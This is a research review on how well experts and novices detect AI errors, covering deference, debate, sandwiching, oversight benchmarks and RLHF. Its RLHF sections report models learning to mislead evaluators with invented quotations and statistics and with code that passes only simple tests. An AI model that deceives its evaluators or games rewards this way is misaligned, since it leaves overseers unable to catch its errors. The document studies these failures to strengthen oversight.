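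The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It had no clear effect among those who were 51 or older, had no postgraduate degree, taught science or were less confident with technology, though the differences between these groups are uncertain. Teaching experience made no significant difference.

This experiment measured teachers' deference to a wrong score more than their ability to notice it was wrong. They could work out the fair score by counting the correct parts, so some presumably saw that the 5 was wrong and changed it only partly, or not at all. Like the dermatology physicians who gave up right answers after seeing a model's wrong ones, teachers did not always reject an error they knew enough to reject. The experiment also had no group of non-teachers, who could have counted the correct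 parts just as easily.

Even so, the experiment shows that expert judgements can change while the error stays the same. The effect can also go the other way: physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated AI answers as less accurate when they knew the source. A researcher who tells experts, but not novices, that a model wrote an answer could therefore widen or narrow the gap. Researchers should give both groups the same information about the source and report what it was.

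### Errors that experts and models share

Experts sometimes get the answer wrong even when they look carefully and don't defer to anyone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five designs to diagnose skin conditions from close-up photographs. All five designs got the same 823 images wrong. If each network's mistakes had fallen on images at random, all five would be expected to share no more than about three.

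Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the images that the networks had all got wrong (the difficult set) and 80 that they had all got right (the control set). Most of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis for 152 of the difficult images and 74 of the controls. That diagnosis was correct for 45 of the difficult images (29.6%) and 49 of the controls (66.2%). The dermatologists recognised 53% of the melanomas in the difficult set and 90% in the control set. They recognised none of the 14 difficult cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

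Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of this. Of the 254 difficult images whose labels Cino and colleagues could trace, 245 had diagnoses confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope. Poor photographs explain some of the errors, because the dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise inadequate to diagnose. Other photographs may lack the information needed to tell one disease from another, in which case more training would not help anyone who had only the photograph.

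The dermatologists made their own diagnoses, so their accuracy isn't quite a detection rate. A dermatologist who mistakes a melanoma for a different disease may still see that the network's answer is wrong. Dermatologists might therefore have objected to the network's answer for some of the 70% of patients whom the majority misdiagnosed.

When experts and models make mistakes on the same cases, experts are weakest on the errors they most need to catch. Cino and colleagues point out that doctors' lower accuracy on cases where an AI is wrong may be due to the difficulty of the cases rather than the AI's influence. This would fit the earlier finding that dermatology physicians more often started with a wrong answer when the language model was wrong. When two readers tend to miss the same errors, capture–recapture also underestimates the number of undiscovered errors, whether the second reader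 is a person or a model.

### Lie detection and a gap of nearly zero

Unlike most of the experiments above, research on lie detection includes a direct comparison of professionals with everyone else. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who had judged whether strangers were lying. The judges decided on the spot, without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50%.

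Participants correctly called 47% of lies deceptive, but they also called 39% of true statements deceptive. If people either notice a lie or guess, these figures imply that they notice only about 13% of lies.

In 19 of the studies, experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors judged the same statements as non-experts. Across 20 comparisons, the experts' accuracy was 0.025 standard deviations lower than the non-experts', with a 95% interval from 0.105 lower to 0.055 higher. Aamodt and Custer (2006) similarly found, across 108 studies with 16,537 participants, that professional lie catchers were no more accurate than students and other citizens.

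The gap between experts and novices in detecting lies is close to zero, but lies are well hidden from both groups. This is probably because there is little for an expert to see. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examines whether people perform poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because lying produces few reliable ones. Most of the behaviours that researchers have studied have little or no connection with lying.

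Another possibility is that these professionals were not experts. Police officers hear a lot of lies, but they often don't find out which statements were false, so they may get little useful practice. Some groups with a special interest or skill in deception have done better. In *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, two such law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists judged videotapes very accurately. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports the resulting dispute, in which the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan argued that researchers will find differences in ability if they pick their subjects appropriately. Bond and DePaulo disagree, noting that accuracy of about 70% appears mainly on tests with few statements, where some people or groups will score well by chance. A researcher who selects experts by their scores on one test should therefore measure the expert-novice gap on another.

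Lies also differ from a model's errors in how they can be checked. The participants had to judge strangers mostly from their words and manner, while someone reading a chatbot's answer can often look up the facts. But DHInsights describes experiments with a similar result for AI, in which doctors failed to notice that an AI had misclassified patients' sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment, patients healed equally often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it had no effect. Their results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study. To notice the mistake, the doctors had to compare healing rates, and medical knowledge may not help much with that.

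### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

An expert may also suspect that something is wrong but be unable to say what. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this difficulty in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is better. The hope is that a system defending the truth can always point to the flaw in its opponent's case. Barnes and Christiano tested the method with people as both debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and wrote that they did not have a fix for it.

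Suppose someone claims that a 600-digit number is prime and supports the claim with a thousand statements, each of the form "the number has no factor in this range." A mathematician can quickly show with a test that the number is not prime. At least one of the statements must then be false, but identifying it requires locating a factor, which could take longer than anyone is prepared to wait.

Usually there is no quick way to test an argument's conclusion. If an expert gives each step of a 50-step argument a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The expert should therefore doubt the conclusion, even though no single step looks suspicious. But the expert would have the same doubts about a sound argument of the same length, so an honest debater who can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere gives the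 judge no way to tell a flawed argument from a sound one.

When an expert suspects that a long argument contains an error but can't find it, the expert detection rate depends heavily on what counts as a flag. If doubt is enough, an expert who distrusts every 50-step argument has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%. If the expert has to name the faulty step and can only guess, the detection rate is 2%, the same as for a novice who guesses, so the gap is zero. Requiring evaluators to locate the error is normally a good way to rule out guesses, but here it would also discard the expert's justified suspicion.

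### Labels that do not depend on expert reading

To count the errors that experts miss, researchers need another way to find them. The flaws in the *BMJ* papers were planted, so the researchers already knew about them, and the dermatology study used tissue examinations. A pathologist still has to interpret the tissue, but it is much better evidence than a photograph. For computer programs, tests can reveal a mistake that every reader overlooked, although they only cover the situations that somebody thought to include.

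Later events can also supply the label. Bond and DePaulo note that outside the laboratory, people rarely discover a lie from the speaker's behaviour at the time. They usually find out days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or other people. Following up a model's predictions or advice can reveal errors in the same way, but it is slow and the outcomes can mislead. A patient may recover despite following bad advice, or get worse after following good advice.

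In mathematics, a computer can check the reasoning itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) states that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

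Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so confident wording and length can't help a faulty proof pass. It also reports where a check fails, so it can locate a flaw that nobody can find in a long argument. A researcher could use such checks to label proofs as valid or invalid, then measure how many of the invalid ones expert mathematicians accept.

However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from a known set at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone accidentally replaced the zeta function with one that never equals zero, the formal statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the proof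 doesn't rely on any extra unproved assumptions. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians know it well. It would be much harder for a claim such as "this software is safe", where people may disagree about what the formal version should include.

The label also applies only to the formal proof. If a chatbot explains the proof in English, the explanation may contain mistakes that Lean does not check for, and most readers will judge the explanation. A failed check does not show that a theorem is false, because the proof may only lack a detail that a mathematician could easily supply.

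Experts who catch nearly every error in short proofs may miss far more in work such as plans. Researchers would have much more trouble discovering this, because no program can check whether a plan is wise.

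## Oversight experiments that try to close the gap

Someone who misses an error alone may catch it with good help. Researchers studying *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, test which kinds of help work. They often compare assisted novices with experts, which yields a number much like the detection gap. But they use this number to judge the help, and they want it to fall.

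### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge the result. The experts stay out until then because the experiment imitates a future in which a model knows more than anyone and there is no expert to ask.

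Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in which people chatted with an Anthropic language model to answer multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams, and others from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. The experiment used answer keys instead of expert judges and took its expert scores from earlier estimates.

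| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap without the model | 32.8 points | 44.9 points |
| Gap with the model | 14.6 points | 16.7 points |

Access to the model cut the gap with experts by more than half on both tests. The gap sizes are approximate, because the 90% for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. The QuALITY gap therefore has more to do with time than with expertise. The results cover only four people per test, after Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth on each who scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). Including those two would have narrowed the unaided gaps to about 27 and 37 points.

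#### A smaller gap for the same error

The exam questions were just as hard after the researchers switched on the chat window, and the same would be true of errors. In the Rasch model, help counts as extra skill, so the gap can change while an error's difficulty stays the same. Suppose an assistant raises the novices' skill from 0 to 1. They then detect the middling error, which has a difficulty of 1, 50% of the time instead of 26.9%, and the gap falls from 46 points to 23. If the experts' skill also rises by 1, they detect the error 88% of the time and the gap is 38 points.

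The error is arguably less hidden from a novice who has an assistant, since how hidden it is depends on the evaluator's tools. But this isn't evidence that the model has started making more obvious mistakes.

Help can also raise accuracy without making people better at spotting a model's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues and found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. (People may also have talked longer about harder questions.)

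A rough calculation supports the suggestion. The MMLU questions had four options, so a score of 57.2% means that the non-experts knew about 43% of the answers if they guessed the rest at random. The model also got 57.2% right when asked directly. If the non-experts answered the 43% themselves and copied the model on the remaining 57%, and the model got 57.2% of those right, they would score 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%, which they could have reached without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer.

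### Questions chosen for their gap

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues used a gap between experts and non-experts to find hard questions. Their test, GPQA, has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, with a 25% chance of being right, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%. That is a gap of 41 points, compared with 31 points between their raw scores.

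The best-known part of the test is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection guarantees a large gap among the people who did the checking. Some of the experts were probably lucky and some of the non-experts unlucky, so new experts would tend to do worse on the same questions and new non-experts better. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores for Diamond, but those are the scores for the full set. The expert checkers scored 100% on Diamond because it includes only questions they both answered correctly.

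GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. Artificial Analysis now lists a top Diamond score of 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed Diamond from its main index because the best models had saturated it. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company no longer runs the test on new models for the same reason.

A non-expert who copied GPT-6 Astra's answers on GPQA would score about 96%, so even perfect experts would lead by less than 4 points. The questions are as hard for an unaided person as they were in 2023. GPQA's non-expert score is now useful only as a record of what skilled people could do with half an hour and a search engine.

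GPQA scores also measure how often people can answer a question themselves, so they aren't quite detection rates.

### Solutions with marked errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides material much closer to what a detection-gap study needs. It contains five datasets of long answers, some sound and some flawed, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the artificial language Lojban. For most of the flawed answers, the datasets record where the error is or what is wrong.

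They also had experts judge many of the answers. Each detection rate below is the share of flawed items that the experts called flawed. For law, Lojban and surgery, each item is one sentence of an argument.

| Material | Expert detection rate | False alarm rate | Correctly described the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programs | 97.8% | 0.9% | Not tested |
| Surgery | 89.7% | 8.5% | 84.6% |
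| Lojban | 86.7% | 1.2% | 86.7% |
| Law | 81.6% | 3.6% | 58.7% |
| Medical exam questions | 44.4% | 8.1% | 34.4% |

A single expert judged law and Lojban, while the surgery figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians. Even so, the subjects differ widely. A detection gap could be as large as 98 points for the programs, but no larger than 44 for the medical exam answers. Recchia and colleagues had chosen mostly exam questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and clinicians typically spent about half an hour on each, with internet access.

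The faulty programs were also chosen to be difficult, since GPT-4 had failed to find the bug in any of them. Programmers caught nearly all of these bugs, so an error well hidden from a model may be obvious to a human expert.

Recchia and colleagues gave the same tasks to several models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. Most did better than the individual clinician on the medical exam answers, but in Lojban all did worse than the expert. On some datasets, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling sound answers from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. Human experts' detection rate in law showed a similar drop, from 82% to 59%, when a flag had to name the error to count.

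GPQA Diamond Plus suits detection-gap tests particularly well. For 191 of the Diamond questions, it contains a correct solution and a deceptive one, with the first false step marked. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web and use a calculator. They did not test whether non-experts were fooled. None of the five datasets includes novice detection rates, and GPQA Diamond Plus also lacks a human expert rate. A researcher would have to recruit both groups and keep them away from current chatbots, because the deceptive solutions all end in a wrong answer, and a novice could ask a chatbot for the right answer and reject the solution without reading it.

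### Help that made little difference

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban that most participants would lack the knowledge to answer. The participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's accuracy was 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

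Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Of the 192 participants, 72 (37.5%) ended up with the right answer, but this overstates the detection rate. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot itself argued for the right answer, and in others the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant or had learned nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues found only 40 cases (21% of the 192) in which the participant caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it said. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers.

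Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading them did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it did make participants more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

#### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

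Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would help a non-expert. Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help and also scored 73%. Their individual scores varied widely, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors people caught. Someone who accepts every AI answer scores 75%, and so does someone who catches 60% of the wrong answers but rejects 20% of the right ones. Recchia and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy on the AI's wrong answers alone, and again found no significant difference between the two groups.

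Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion. Alternatively, web pages may be misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Either way, researchers can't assume that novices will notice more errors just because they have more time.

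### Critiques and debates

Showing people possible errors seems more promising than telling them what to research. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and others in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could also read a model's critiques. The experiment measured detection directly, and the flaws were there whether or not people had the critiques.

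Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and non-experts decided which was true. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. When a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half of the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

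The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The debate judges also started lower than the people who heard one side, which left them more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which is well within the margin of error for that difference. Debate seems to help people correct false beliefs, but these results can't show that it works better than a single adviser.

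*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used AI models as judges, so its results are not novice detection rates. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The reference labels came from program tests and hidden answers. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that solved the problem.

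The judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions and is reported here on a 100-point scale. With a critic, three of the five pairs of models improved by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. The other two pairs did not improve. In the three pairs that improved, the judges' miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

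Unlike the others, the successful pairs had a critic that was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern would be worth testing on people, because a novice might also stop checking once a critic seems to be doing it.

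Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first message, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to help novices with little effort. This result doesn't settle whether debate would work on obfuscated arguments, the long arguments described earlier whose flaws are very hard to locate.

### Help with stating what one wants

A non-expert may also fail to notice a problem because they never worked out what the model should produce. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to people who want a website but can't write professional requirements for one. Their system divides the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to answer "don't know" or "don't care". It then writes the requirements document. An evaluator, in the role of the expert, checks how many of the user's intended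 requirements the document satisfies.

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the system satisfied 55.4% of the requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues report this difference of 19.5 percentage points as a 54% improvement, which is a relative figure. Google's coding tool satisfied 46.4% working from the initial request alone, 9 points less than the system.

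In the main tests, one language model played the user and another played the expert. A real non-expert also tried the system on ten cases, and scores again rose as the user answered more questions. Nobody measured how well a professional would have done with the same system, so the gap between non-expert and expert supervision is unknown. The user may have noticed that requirements were missing from the document, or the system may never have asked about them, so the 44.6% of requirements left out cannot be counted as missed errors.

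### Reporting the help along with the rate

A novice detection rate means little unless the researcher also reports what help the novices had. The report should include the time limit and whether they had web access. *Confirmation bias* suggests that it also matters whether people saw the AI's answer before doing their own research. If they had an AI assistant, the report should name the exact version, because chatbot scores on GPQA Diamond have risen from 39% in 2023 to 96% now.

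The novice detection rate can also depend on whether the assistant is the model being tested. Bowman and colleagues had people question the same model whose answers they were judging. This is the right design for testing oversight, but a model that has made an error may repeat it when a novice asks about it. A different model might expose the error, which would raise the novice rate even though neither the novices nor the error had changed.

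To measure concealment, researchers could test both novices and experts with and without one fixed form of help, such as an assistant. If novices detect a smaller share of a new model's errors in both conditions, those errors are probably harder to notice. If the share falls only when novices have the assistant, the assistant may be worse at finding that kind of error, and the researchers should test it separately before drawing conclusions about the novices.

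## How training on human feedback changes the gap

Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to test them. This training can widen or narrow the gap even if every remaining error is as easy to notice as before.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a fixed set of questions. Both experts and novices notice 60 of them, only experts notice 30, and neither group notices the other 10. The developer first trains the model on novices' feedback. Novices can only penalise errors they notice, so this training removes 50 of the 60 errors that both groups notice and none of the others. The developer then switches to expert feedback, which removes 25 of the 30 errors that only experts notice.

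| | Both notice | Only experts notice | Neither notices | Novice detection rate | Expert detection rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| After novice feedback | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| After expert feedback | 10 | 5 | 10 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Novice feedback doubles the gap, although the model has only stopped making half of its errors. Novices miss the same 40 errors before and after this training. Expert feedback then reduces the gap to 20 points, lower than at the start, even though the share of errors hidden from both groups has grown from 10% to 40%. Someone who watched only the gap might wrongly think the remaining errors were easy to find.

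In this example, the gap is the share of errors that only experts notice, so removing any other error widens it. If the developer had first used program tests to remove the 10 errors that neither group noticed, the gap would have risen from 30 points to 33.

Training could also make individual errors harder to notice. Suppose the model still makes all 100 errors after novice feedback, but has learned to argue so well for 50 of the obvious ones that only experts see them. Novices then detect 10% of the errors and experts detect 90%, a gap of 80 points. This is much worse for users than the selection effect in the table, because novices miss 90 errors instead of 40. The gap widens in both cases, but a researcher who knows about all the errors can tell the two apart by counting how many errors novices miss on the same set of questions.

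### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, had 7 billion parameters each and are small and old by today's standards.

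For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, each with a different reward. The task-specific reward model predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The general one predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how reviewers test programs. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

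Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the answers in the reading task and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped other recruits after a practice round, for reasons such as agreeing blindly with the model or submitting verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

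| Task and reward | Change in approval | Overall error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved more of their outputs and missed many more of the wrong ones. The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading comparisons and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible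 people. The programming result is the least certain of the three, with a p-value of 0.049.

People may have missed more errors partly because they became more lenient. Checking this fully would require the false alarm rate, which is not one of the four measures Wen and colleagues report, but the overall error rates provide some evidence. The reading model was right about half the time, so someone who approved every answer would be wrong about half the time. People were wrong 58.5% of the time with the task-specific reward, so the arguments probably misled them, and 48.2% of the time with the general reward, which leniency alone could explain.

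The researchers also counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an evaluator who was unsure about a wrong answer was scored as detecting the error. Part of the increase may therefore come from evaluators who went from unsure to fairly confident that a wrong answer was right.

#### How far selection can explain the result

Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This limits the selection effect, because questions that the model learned to answer can't affect the comparison. The sampling procedure implies about 100 such questions for each comparison. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on each change would be about 13 points, which is smaller than the 18 to 24 point increases in the miss rate.

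In the reading task, this method removes nearly all of the selection effect. Each question had only one wrong option, so the model made the same mistake before and after training, and only its argument changed. Before training, an argument might defend one option at the start and the other at the end. The trained models argued more consistently, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. One supported its claim that free access to journals would increase publishers' funds with made-up figures about national economies, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. This is good evidence that the same error became harder for these people to notice.

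The programming result is harder to interpret because two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs. The reward favoured programs that passed the two simplest tests, so training tended to remove the bugs that simple tests catch and leave the ones they miss. This is the same selection effect, but on bugs instead of questions. For one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. The evaluator found the error in the untrained model's program but accepted the trained model's, which passed every test the evaluator had written.

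The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests instead of following the logic. Different bugs and less readable code could both have raised the miss rate, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

#### What would have happened to the gap

This experiment compared the judgments of one group of evaluators, who had a time limit, with reference labels from program tests or from people who had no time limit. It did not compare novices with experts. The programming students are hard to classify as novices because they had experience with Python and had passed the practice round. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with differing abilities as a limitation.

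On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9% after training. Suppose experts had started at 90%, for a gap of 31 points. If their rate had stayed at 90%, the gap would have grown to about 55 points. If it had fallen to 65.9%, the gap would have stayed the same. If it had fallen further, the gap would have shrunk even though the errors had become harder for everyone to notice.

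The Rasch model roughly predicts that if experts' odds of detection stay 7.4 times the evaluators', as in the earlier example, the expert detection rate falls from 91% to 80% and the gap grows from 32 points to 45. But experts may not keep that advantage here, because the evaluators had to find the relevant lines in a 5,000-token passage, and an expert in literature with the same three minutes might not be much faster.

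To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and tested people on 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, this reward depended only on the answer, so the explanations were often unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "not sure". The large increases in missed errors therefore probably came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

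### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the experiment may explain much of the effect. When they trained a reading model with the original code, it chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original study's published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

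They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

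Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the general reward and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while accuracy in the original set-up had fallen from about 52% to 50%. They had also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering.

To separate these changes, they ran the new model with the old, shortened passages. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages account for most of the improvement. But even with the short passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline may therefore have depended on the older model or on the lack of reasoning, as well as on the missing text.

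The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, so the evidence against the programming result is weaker.

#### Accuracy and concealment

They also did not repeat the human study, so they can't say how often people would have missed the repaired model's errors. A more accurate model's wrong answers may still be more persuasive. Suppose the repaired model's errors had become as convincing as those in the original experiment, with the miss rate rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 questions, people would have missed about 24 of the model's 51 wrong answers before training and about 20 of its 28 wrong answers after. Users would have been slightly better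 off, although each remaining error would have been much harder to notice.

The original authors replied that they had limited the information on purpose. They said people often lack the time to check a long article, so a reward model that never sees the article imitates a realistic reviewer. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that popular training software also shortens them. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice, and that the judges in the earlier research it drew on had several other sources of information for checking an argument.

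The reply is reasonable for a company whose reviewers rate summaries of documents they haven't read. It is a weaker defence of the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a developer would normally give the model enough text to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong this effect is in ordinary training.

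The dispute matters less for judging the gap as a measure, because people missed more of the model's wrong answers to the same reading questions after training, whatever the cause. Researchers could therefore show experts and novices the arguments from before and after training and see whether the gap widens.

### Literary style after training on books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared experts with lay readers before and after a different kind of training. For these papers, 28 trained writers imitated the styles of 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had studied or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing. AI models received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each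 author.

Judges saw two unlabeled passages, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose the better-written one. In a separate test of style, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose which of the two imitated it more closely. The 28 writers were the expert judges, but they never judged their own work. The lay judges were college-educated people recruited online.

The prompted passages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. The table gives Chakrabarty and Dhillon's figures for how often the majority of judges preferred the human passage.

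| Judgement | AI passages | Experts | Lay readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Prompted | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 points |
| Writing quality | Fine-tuned | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 points |
| Closeness to the author's style | Prompted | 72.0% | 52.7% | 19.3 points |
| Closeness to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 18.9% | 20.0% | −1.1 points |

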